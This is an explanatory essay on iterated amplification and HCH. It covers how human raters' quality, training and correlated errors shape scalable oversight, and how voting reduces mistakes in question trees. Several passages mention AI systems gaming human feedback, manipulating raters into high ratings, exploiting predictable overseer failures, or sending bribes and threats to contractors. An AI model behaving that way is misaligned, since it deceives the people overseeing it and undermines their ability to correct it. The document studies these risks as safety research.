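# Human feedback quality in iterated amplification and HCH

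## How amplification builds a judge out of many short human answers

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions that no person could answer or check alone. It alternates between amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person works on a question with help from copies of the AI, each of which handles a small piece. In distillation, a new version of the AI learns to produce the same result by itself. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, described its idealised limit, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), as a vast tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves.

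Iterated amplification and HCH are both approaches to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) defines as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance. Nearly all the judgement in the finished system comes indirectly from people answering short questions. The result may therefore depend heavily on who those people are and what they get wrong, though researchers disagree about how much.

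### Tasks that a rater cannot judge

The usual way to get human judgement into an AI system is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the AI to score well with the reward model. This works roughly as long as people can tell good output from bad. When they can't, the AI is still rewarded for whatever looks good, and MIT's course page *Week 2* warns that systems trained to satisfy human feedback can exploit shortcuts and optimise appearances.

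*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. In Go, a program can supply the signal by applying the rules to determine who won. In driving, a person can judge whether the car is driving well. But nobody can tell whether a city's transit system will be good just by looking at the plans, and the same is true of economic policy and the security of a large computer network. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting to see how the transit system turns out would take ten years per data point. One could instead train on a proxy such as users' reported satisfaction, but an agent that optimizes it strongly enough may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

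### One round, with a question about eye surgery

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), makes two assumptions about people. The first is that a person who can't do a whole task can still identify smaller parts of it. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts directly, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, the task can be done without anyone understanding all of it.

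*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of delegation, gives the example of someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the operation pays for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The asker has no good way to choose between them, but can check answers to much smaller questions, such as which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts or in the most recent clinical trial. Those answers help with the harder question of which factors to consider. The next step is to compare surgery and glasses on each factor, and the last is to decide.

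Call the person H and the current model X, as Christiano and colleagues do, and suppose that X has already learned the smallest questions from people who read the posts and wrote down what they found. A round then goes like this:

1. H receives the question "What factors should I consider?" and looks for pieces of it that X can already handle.
2. H asks one copy of X about the Reddit posts and gets back "appearance, cost, risk of complications". H asks another copy about the clinical trial.
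3. H reads both answers, decides what to keep, and writes a list. H and the copies of X together make up the amplified system, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$.
4. The developers collect many such questions with their final answers and train X to go straight from the one to the other. X now does alone what had taken a person and several copies of X.

In a later round, H can take on the whole question about surgery and get the list of factors directly from X. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the loop as one line of pseudocode, `A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))`, repeated for as long as it helps.

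X begins by answering at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions unaided. X learns to copy those answers, and H can then use X's help on slightly harder questions. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only "10% better" than one, X still has something to learn from.

They also save on human labour. Each round leaves a transcript

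$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A),$$

in which the subquestions $Q_i$ and the final answer $A$ come from H, and the subanswers $A_i$ come from X. A further model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's moves, and H′ then generates the training data for X in H's place. (In their own 2018 experiments a hand-written algorithm played the part of H.) A modest amount of human work goes a long way under this arrangement, and so do the habits of the particular humans who did it.

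The number of people that X in effect imitates grows quickly with each round. One commenter on Cotra's summary calculated that if each person has two helpers and the initial model is useless, X imitates a group of $2^n - 1$ people after $n$ rounds. With $k$ helpers each, the number is $(k^n - 1)/(k - 1)$. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the reader imagines having fifteen minutes and 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom has another 100. That makes 10,101 people working on the question, including the reader.

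Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that uses a slow search to improve on its quick guesses at good moves, then trains itself to predict what the search would find. The two differ in a way that matters greatly for human error. The rules of Go settle who won, so a bad habit eventually loses games. Iterated amplification has no such outside check, because what counts as a good answer is, as Christiano and colleagues put it, only implicit in how the human combines the subanswers.

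### HCH, the tree in the limit

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (January 2016, reposted in 2018) defines the limit using a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

The connection with training is a fixed point. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model $M$. Training $M$ again and again to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ pushes it towards a model that the procedure no longer changes, $M = \mathrm{Amp}(M)$, and that model is HCH. Getting there exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH describes what the training aims at and no one will ever run it. It is also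 a family of targets more than a single one. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's text, gave it two parameters: which human sits in the tree, and how long each copy gets to think. (The clock stops while a copy waits for answers.)

Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what such a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. That is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with some extra machinery for passing data around, though he granted that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus. The doubt is that a great deal of work in short sittings may not add up to what one person learns over years.

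The literature uses the name HCH for two structures. In weak HCH, questions go down the tree and answers come back up, and nothing else passes between the copies. A copy knows only what H already knew plus what the question contains. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the problem with the task of sorting a million-item list, which nobody could hand to the first person. In a comment on Christiano's text, the reader Vaniver observed that copies in separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

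Strong HCH relaxes this by letting the copies send each other messages, ask follow-up questions of a copy they have already consulted, and read and write a shared memory. They can also pass along pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of data or another copy. The recipient can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Ought notes that pointers make the tree computationally universal, meaning that it can in principle carry out any computation, with each person doing one tiny step. In his later writing, Christiano generally uses "HCH" without an adjective to mean the strong form.

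The definition doesn't settle on one answer unless the questions shrink. Suppose Hugh puts every question to the machine unchanged and repeats what comes back. Richard Kennaway raised this case in the comments on Christiano's text. It produces an endless chain of Hughs in which nobody does any work, and every possible answer satisfies the definition. If the machine says "yes", Hugh says "yes", so the machine has imitated him perfectly, and the same would be true if it said "no". Cousin_it suggested a worse solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the queries aren't well-founded, meaning that some chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad solutions takes separate work.

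The fix is for each person to ask only questions smaller than the one they received. Ought enforces this with a budget of calls. A person who asks a subquestion passes on part of their own budget with it, so the budget eventually runs out. People with no budget left have to answer alone, and their answers determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top. Without an enforced limit, whether the recursion ends depends on how H habitually divides questions. This is the first way in which the definition itself depends on the human.

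### Writing answers and rating them

Christiano's 2016 text describes versions of HCH that someone could build. In the imitation version, HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict one person's next answer, given that the person can consult P's other predictions. Christiano expects this to give worse predictions than having P predict the output of HCH directly, but it is easier to implement.

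In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A produces whatever output gets the best evaluation from a human, H, who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. For the eye surgery question, the model offers "No, the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits", and H rates this answer instead of writing one. H first asks what factors matter and how the options compare, and gets answers from a model whose work on such questions has been evaluated in the same way. At the lowest level, a person reads the ten posts and rewards whichever of two lists of factors fits them better. Ought calls this factored evaluation and describes it as in effect amplification with reinforcement learning as the distillation step.

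The word "rater" fits the people in max-HCH exactly but the people in HCHᴾ only loosely, because those in HCHᴾ supply answers for the model to copy and never score anything. The term "bottom-level rater" can cover both, meaning a person who answers or scores a small question directly, without delegating any of it.

Questions about raters apply to the version of the method that Christiano preferred, in which the AI is trained to maximise the overseer's approval. Explanations often lead with imitation instead, because its limit is easy to picture. In a comment he contributed to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano called maximising approval "my preferred approach to distillation". He added that the overseer would have to be a person working with AI, because an unaided human wouldn't understand what the system was doing at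 all. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes an AI that optimises for something like the rating from 1 to 5 that a person would give each action, with imitation used mostly to start the process.

The choice also changes how H's weaknesses affect the model. A model that imitates H copies H's blind spot, while a model trained to win H's approval is rewarded for finding it. One commenter on Cotra's summary wanted separate names for the two designs for roughly this reason, and considered imitation safe and optimisation against a reward unsafe.

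### Where the people come in

People contribute most visibly at the leaves, where someone reads the posts and reports what they contain. People also decide how to split a question, which takes some sense of what could matter before anyone has looked. If H never thinks to ask how patients fare ten years after the operation, the people further down the tree won't supply the answer, however careful they are.

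Somebody then has to combine the pieces, which takes value judgements as well as facts. In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues list judgements about how to compare different benefits, what risks to accept, and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. The person with glasses has to decide how much a small chance of damaged sight counts against years without lenses. The hope is that X will learn such judgements from H while learning everything else.

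People won't always have to do all of this by hand. Once X is sophisticated enough, it can propose subquestions and help with the weighing, and Hubinger notes that the model can take H's place some fraction of the time. Even then, the model will have learned from people how to split questions and weigh the answers.

### What HCH was meant to solve

Developers may train an AI towards a bad target, or training may produce a model that doesn't pursue the target. The first problem is one of outer alignment, which Hubinger frames as whether people would like a model that really was trying to achieve the objective. The second is one of inner alignment, where the model pursues something else and merely performs well in training.

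HCH was an answer to the outer problem. With ordinary RLHF, a model that perfectly achieves the target gives people whatever they rate highest, including things they rate highly by mistake. With imitative amplification, perfect success means HCH, which consists of people answering questions. Hubinger argues that all the optimisation power should then come from humans whose behaviour the designers can control, which gives some hope of making it safe. This replaces a hard question about a training target with the more familiar one of what many people would say if they worked on a problem together. Hubinger adds that the answer probably depends heavily on the specific humans and the policy they follow.

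Inner alignment gives no help with that part. A model that pursues its target faithfully will reproduce the tree's judgement, errors included.

Christiano called HCH the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. He thought that if Hugh is wary of strange questions and of answers he can't follow, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but is also less capable. Christiano didn't know whether one person could achieve both, and he qualified the best case with "At least when the human is suitably prudent and wise."

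## Whether the human in the tree is a crowd worker, a trained worker or a research team

The definition of HCH doesn't guarantee Christiano's proviso that the human is prudent and wise. HCH is equally well defined whether the human is a careful philosopher or a tired person paid by the task. The definition also doesn't specify how much training Hugh has had or whether anyone checks his work. The researcher William Saunders thought that a common picture of H misleads people about why HCH might be safe, and he described three quite different things that H could be.

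### Bob, Alice and the manual

In the first picture, H is a man called Bob who does small jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace. Bob gets a question in ordinary language and has a short time to answer it or pass parts of it to other workers. He sees nothing of the larger problem. The argument for safety starts from the premise that Bob means well, has human concepts, and reasons the way people do. Since the workers write to each other in plain language, someone could also read their messages. So the tree should stay within the kinds of reasoning that people use and be less likely to misread what people want in some strange way.

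In the second picture, "H" is a lookup table instead of Bob. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers, who write down 100 million questions that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each question, they also write the subquestions to ask and some simple code that combines the answers. The argument for this system depends on whether the team has written good rules, and the evidence for that would be the team's knowledge of AI safety, proofs about the system, and demonstrations of it working. Bob's good intentions no longer matter to the argument, and without his common sense, nobody would notice a wrong entry or an unanticipated typo in a question. At ten minutes per entry, writing the table would also take more than 8,000 years of full-time work.

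In the third picture, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team can roughly predict what he will do because it has run many experiments with people like him. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained translator can translate any of them. Bob is in effect a compressed version of the table, and the system needs him only because the full table is too big to write down. The system's safety still comes mainly from Alice's preparation. If the manual contains bad advice, every worker who follows it faithfully will make the same mistake. Bob may also use the manual in ways the team didn't predict from its experiments.

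Saunders called the first picture incomplete. He accepted that a tree of Bobs might be safer than a computation with no people in it, but he found the tree hard to trust as it grew. It might hand over control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computational process. Good intentions don't prevent that if nobody has worked out beforehand which ways of splitting a question are safe.

Saunders's earlier *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) gives an example of a mistake Bob could easily make. Suppose he gets the question "What action does the user want me to take?" and splits it into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This split isn't corrigible, though it looks sensible. Corrigible here means roughly that it keeps the system open to correction by the people it serves. The split produces an action optimised for an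 approximate model of the user's values, and the action may be badly wrong wherever the model is inaccurate. A manual could warn Bob about this, but without one he would have to notice the problem himself in a few minutes, without knowing what the answer was for.

### How much H may read

The lookup table follows from a security measure that Christiano himself proposed. Saunders explains that many of Christiano's texts suggest a "high bandwidth" overseer, who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read whatever they like about a task. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt this person, and a corrupted copy of H could then try to corrupt others.

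Christiano proposed limiting what H can see. A "low bandwidth" overseer accepts inputs only from a finite set and passes everything else along without reading it. Christiano speculated that a set of $10^8$ inputs would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $(10^4)^2 = 10^8$ possible two-word phrases and $10^{28}$ seven-word phrases, so H would be reading somewhere between two and seven words at a time. Because the inputs are finite, someone could record H's response to each one and use that record in place of H. Alice's table has 100 million entries, the same size as the set Christiano guessed to be safe. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth human could.

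Limiting H to low bandwidth gives up most of what made a human attractive in the first place. People have a lot of knowledge they can use only when they see the whole of something. A translator who sees a sentence in small fragments will translate it worse, and Christiano accepted losses like this, provided that H could safely use translations from somebody else. A high-bandwidth H could also read a summary of a difficult decision and make a good enough choice without any explicit theory of decision-making. For a low-bandwidth H, researchers would have to work out such a theory beforehand, along with a precise account of corrigibility and enough philosophy to know how the tree should approach philosophical questions. Saunders thought that "AI learns to reason from humans" no longer described this well, because people would first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI would then learn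 from that.

### Whether the researchers have to solve everything first

One commenter on the three pictures asked whether two of them give up the advantage that had made people optimistic about Christiano's approach. Daniel Dewey had argued that this approach was more likely to survive unforeseen problems than the formal research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because an AI that learns to reason in ways people endorse doesn't depend on researchers to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. But Alice's team does have to find those problems in advance, and so does the team behind the manual, to the extent that Bob only unpacks their table. The same two pictures have also been compared to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write the rules by hand. On that view, HCH hasn't made the original problem much smaller.

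Saunders agreed "to some extent". With the table, the team needs a way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. With the manual, Bob can still do some of the work. He can read past a typo that the table couldn't handle, although a low-bandwidth Bob won't notice much more than that. Saunders also thought that Alice's job differed from MIRI's, which was to find a compact theory of good reasoning. Alice's team can make the system more robust by adding to it in bulk. For example, it can automatically add misspelled versions of every question, or a thousand different sanity checks that flag when something has gone wrong. The team would still need a process to correct any way in which the reasoning could fail, so Saunders considered the task perhaps easier than MIRI's but "still tricky to get right".

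That is a fairly large concession. The manual has an advantage over the table because Bob becomes more useful the more he can read, but this is also its main danger, since what he reads might corrupt him.

Hubinger thought that much depended on the humans and their policy, but he was more hopeful about controlling them. He thought that this control should also prevent "memetic selection", in which ideas win out because they are good at spreading. He granted that people might still carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose, but thought that there were ways to address this. On capability, he pointed out that an arbitrary, untrained person doesn't need to be able to break down every hard task, as long as the kind of person who supplies the training data can. The abilities of an untrained person are therefore largely irrelevant, but nobody can evaluate HCH without knowing how its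 developers would recruit and train people.

### H as a managed process

Joe Collman raised a related worry with Christiano in *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session. Every H, he said, cares about some things more than about the task. Someone answering a question about cheap sources of protein, for example, may care far more about animal welfare than about the question. When H's values conflict with the task, Collman expected H to write whatever best served those values.

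Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where he disagreed. He saw H as "an actual process we are implementing", not as somebody cut off from the world. He compared it to the way AI developers already worked with contractors, which involved a lot of discussion about the labelling process, the values it might reflect, and the cases where people disagreed. He said that if a model's outputs contained bribes or threats aimed at the contractors, they could report it, and the developers would flag the model, coach the contractors and talk through the tricky cases. He agreed that contractors whose work nobody monitors will sometimes be sloppy, but he didn't think a realistic process would leave them unmonitored.

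He also thought that the larger process H helps to build makes most of the value judgments, and that H doesn't have to be "super creative or wise". This seems to conflict with his 2016 proviso, but the two are consistent if the prudence and wisdom can come from contractors, reviewers and researchers together, so that no one person has to have them. The proviso would then require the developers to manage people well.

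Christiano expected this H to make mistakes, including systematic gaps between what contractors do and what developers want, and he said that these could easily be worse than random. But he thought such mistakes fell well short of anything that "undermines benignness". Roughly, a system is benign if it isn't trying to do something that its users wouldn't want. A tree that wrongly recommends eye surgery has made a mistake, perhaps a serious one. It would stop being benign if it were steering the patient towards some aim of its own, and most human errors don't combine to produce large-scale, goal-directed behaviour like that. He was more worried that heavily optimised outputs from a model might lead H to behave malignly. Any human would find such outputs hard to handle, whatever their motives.

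Collman conceded that he had been thinking too much about an isolated human, but he still had several objections. The model gets the output of a human process that tries to convey what the developers intend, and he thought the pattern of bias in that output might let the model infer things about the process. He also imagined contractors who would rather pass on something more beneficial than what the questioner asked for, but who stick to the question to keep their place on the project. The model would then be learning from people who hide their aims. He thought that every decision is implicitly a value call when H can reply in free text, so his worry wasn't about anyone asking H to make one. He allowed that the whole worry might disappear on closer inspection.

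Collman seems right, at least, that such judgment calls exist. The worker who reads ten posts about eye surgery and lists the factors people mention isn't asked for an opinion, but still decides whether vanity deserves a line, which risk comes first, and what to leave out. A multiple-choice form would narrow the choice, though somebody would have to write the options. But Christiano had already allowed for errors like a slanted list. Such small choices would threaten benignness only if many of them pushed in the same direction, and Collman didn't show that they would.

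### The raters that developers have hired

Christiano's reply relies on how developers actually treat the people they hire, and RLHF provides some evidence about that. On an AI forum, a critic wrote that in practice RLHF means that you "hire some mechanical turkers" and have them think about the task for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web to answer questions, called this mostly wrong and said that most of the challenge is getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale.

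The appendices of *WebGPT* (2021) support the researcher's account on the details. The contractors came from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Surge AI, and usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. Each comparison took about ten minutes. A contractor read both answers, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose between the answers. Under the instructions, which ran to 17 pages by the researcher's account, contractors had to judge only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, not find out whether it was true, because independent research "would have been difficult and subjective".

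The critic withdrew the "few seconds" and agreed that the difference in time was important, but defended the rest of the description. The critic argued that most Mechanical Turk workers have degrees too, and that ten minutes is still only a few minutes. The revised description was of crowd workers with about half an hour of training who think about each item for a few minutes. This description still understates the trial in WebGPT. The researcher estimated that the difference between the crude version and what the team did accounted for about a third of the work on WebGPT, or two thirds including the citations that the model supplied to help the raters.

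At least one well-known project did use "mechanical turkers", though. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a group of around 30 selected workers, about half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week, partly because payment by the task encouraged them to work quickly. They had also earned Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, and the researchers talked to the group every day on Slack, so Bob and the managed process can be the same people.

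OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the fullest account of how a developer chose its raters. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers did the first two tasks themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time and whose replies scored about 6 out of 7. They also asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. Nineteen of the people they hired answered a voluntary survey. Of these, about three quarters were under 35, more than a third had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

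The instructions probably mattered as much as the selection. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The change reversed an important part of what Hubinger means by the policy that the humans follow. The evaluation guidelines also had rules for trading one criterion against another, with an exception for high-stakes matters such as medical advice. For borderline cases, raters were to ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant, and otherwise to use their "best judgment". This left them to make quite open value judgments. Christiano could fairly answer that raters in ordinary RLHF judge whole outputs, whereas H in a tree would mostly handle small pieces.

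These raters were closer to Saunders's third picture than to his first, because they had a manual and somebody checked whether they could follow it. (Google's search raters are closer still. According to a forum comment, Google trains thousands of them on a 200-page handbook.) But the manuals covered how to judge an answer and not how to split a question, which is what Saunders worried about most. The WebGPT team considered breaking its comparisons into significantly simpler tasks but didn't think this would be straightforward. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half the data, so their particular habits had a large effect on it.

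By 2026 the work had moved towards people with professional experience. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", attributes the change to the limits of earlier ratings, which had made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Code was easier to train on because a computer can check whether it runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. Mercor, which supplies such data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for an ideal answer. Workers in the position of Saunders's Bob were therefore writing part of the manual. Each task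 took hours, and other workers reviewed it.

It is harder to tell how well companies choose these people. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50–60 an hour and asks for either recent master's-level study or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" with two to three years of experience. Applicants submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes, and complete a brief paid assessment. *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' survey of job advertisements, found in December 2026 that advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best-paying. Advertised pay is a poor measure of skill, but with a range that wide, "expert rater" probably doesn't mean the same thing everywhere.

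Better credentials don't guarantee the kind of process that Christiano described either. An article on 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who wrote questions and criteria for Mercor. She liked the work and thought it paid well. Her first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She then accepted a second project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before its introductory meeting, and worked until she had to sleep. Christiano's H includes conversations between the contractors and the people who structure the model, but on the first project nobody had told Katya whose model it was. This is only one case, and other projects may run differently.

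## How one person's mistake spreads through the tree

Even if careful recruiting and training produce raters who answer 99 out of 100 small questions correctly, a tree built from these people could still be wrong nearly every time. Whether the developer can do anything about it depends on whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. A random error varies between people or occasions, as when somebody misreads a line late in the day, so asking again will usually expose it. A systematic error is a predictable mistake that most people make on the same kind of question, so asking again mostly produces the same mistake.

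### A thousand leaves at one percent

The simplest calculation assumes that one wrong leaf spoils the whole answer. If each leaf is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a tree with $n$ leaves fails with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If each person gets 1% of questions wrong, a ten-leaf tree fails about 9.6% of the time and a thousand-leaf tree fails 99.996% of the time. For the larger tree to fail only one time in ten, each person could make only about one mistake in 10,000 questions.

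*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives bounds that hold however the errors are related, as long as every part has to be right. The whole is at most as reliable as its weakest part, and its failure rate is at most the sum of the parts' error rates. For a tree with ten leaves that each have a 1% error rate, the failure rate is between 1% and 10%. The upper bound is slightly worse than the rate for independent errors. The rate falls to 1% when all ten leaves go wrong on the same occasions. Shared errors therefore make the tree more reliable, but they become a disadvantage when voting is used to correct mistakes.

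The assumption that one wrong leaf is fatal suits a mathematical proof, where a single bad step breaks the argument, but it is too pessimistic for a lot of other work. If one worker reading a post about eye surgery overlooks the cost, another post will probably mention it, and the list of factors will be the same. H may also notice an odd answer when combining the pieces, or the mistake may be too small to change the decision.

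Overlapping checks can make a tree even more tolerant of mistakes. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) model a task as many small claims, with separate checks that each cover several claims at once. In their example, four language models each check one step of a four-step proof, and some of them return nothing. A check that passes certifies every step it covers, so it can fill in for a missing answer. A failed check identifies the faulty step only if the other steps it covers are already known to be sound. But the theory treats every failure as a missing answer and assumes that any answer that arrives is correct. It leaves out failures that happen together and confidently wrong answers, which are much harder to repair than missing ones.

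The effect of a mistake also depends on whether the AI is trained to imitate the overseer or to earn the overseer's approval. Christiano pointed out that if an overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward shifts by only about 0.01, so an AI trained for approval should still avoid anything the overseer would normally rate as terrible. An AI that imitates the overseer would reproduce the bad answer 1% of the time. Approval training tolerates these failures only if they are unpredictable, since the AI can learn to seek out predictable ones.

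### Asking three people, or five

The usual remedy for random error is to ask several people and take the majority answer. With three people, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability $3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$. If each person has a 1% error rate, that is about 0.03% per leaf, and the thousand-leaf tree fails about 26% of the time. With five people per leaf, it fails about 1% of the time.

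Suppose instead that everybody gets the same 1% of questions wrong. Each person still scores 99% on a test, so a developer looking only at the scores couldn't tell the two cases apart. But all three people now give the same wrong answer, so the tree fails as often as it did without voting. The cases in between aren't much better. In the middle column below, everyone gets the same 0.1% of questions wrong, and each person gets another 0.9% wrong at random.

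| Answers at each leaf | All errors random | A tenth of errors shared by everyone | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Majority of three | 26% | 71% | nearly 100% |
| Majority of five | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |

*How often a thousand-leaf tree fails if each person errs on 1% of questions and one wrong leaf is fatal.*

Asking more than five people hardly improves the middle column, because the shared mistakes alone make the tree fail 63% of the time no matter how many people vote.

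Voting can also do harm. As Aksu notes, a majority gets more reliable as it grows only if each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters brings the majority closer to certain error. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* gives the example that most people wrongly think the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia rather than Harrisburg. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy partly solved this problem by also asking people to predict what others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. According to MIT News, this "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes. It relies on a minority who know the right answer and expect most others to get it wrong.

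HCH has no such minority, because its nodes are all copies of one person. If Hugh thinks that the capital is Philadelphia, so does every copy. Copies can differ by chance, perhaps because one is more distracted than another, but they share everything Hugh has learned and all his blind spots. To make the votes independent, a developer would have to put different people in the tree, which the definition allows only if H is a process that includes several people.

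The copies of the AI have the same problem during training. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked the same model several times with some randomness in its answers, its errors were almost perfectly correlated (median 1.00). Taking the majority of three such answers lowered the average loss from mistakes by only 0.001. Errors were less correlated between different families of models, but the correlation still averaged about 0.6.

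Li and Hai also derive how much error remains in an infinitely large committee. If each member is right with probability $p$ and the underlying correlation is $\rho$, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members who are right 99% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error of about 0.13%. That sounds tiny, but it would spoil a thousand-leaf tree about 74% of the time. Human raters may be less alike than language models, so the exact figure shouldn't carry over, but any positive correlation leaves some error that extra votes can't remove.

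*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

The error rate also depends on where in the tree the votes are counted. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who report either to one counter or to three leads, each of whom passes up only the majority view of three workers. If each worker errs independently 10% of the time, then by the model's formulas the final result is wrong in 0.09% of cases when one person counts all nine votes and in 0.23% when the leads report. The leads' reports lose some information because a lead who saw a vote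 of two to one reports the same thing as a lead who saw three to none. The model also includes occasions when something makes everyone unreliable at once. If each worker errs 80% of the time on such an occasion, counting all nine votes raises the error rate to 98%.

When people check each other's work in sequence, their judgments are not independent. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared annotators who worked independently and decided by majority vote with a chain in which one person labelled an image and others reviewed the labels. The independent group was more accurate. Reviewers in the chain tended to mark too much, and may have hesitated to delete a colleague's labels. But the independent group missed just as many objects as the chain did. This is discouraging for a tree whose workers list the factors in a decision, because omissions are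 the errors that people higher up are least able to see.

### A million steps without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle tests the harsh assumption. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate call to a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. A single wrong move would have counted as failure.

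Instead of taking a fixed number of votes, they kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues' model made roughly one error per thousand answers of ordinary length. At that rate, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. They used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks wouldn't need many more votes.

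Voting until one answer leads by three also works much better in the thousand-leaf tree. With independent errors of 1%, the tree fails only about 0.1% of the time, and each leaf takes just over three answers on average. A majority of five takes up to five answers per leaf and fails ten times as often. Requiring a lead of three saves answers by collecting extra votes only on questions where people disagree.

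But the result needed several favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to work out how to split the puzzle, as H would have to. Each step had one correct answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. The right answer also had to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and the errors had to be close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

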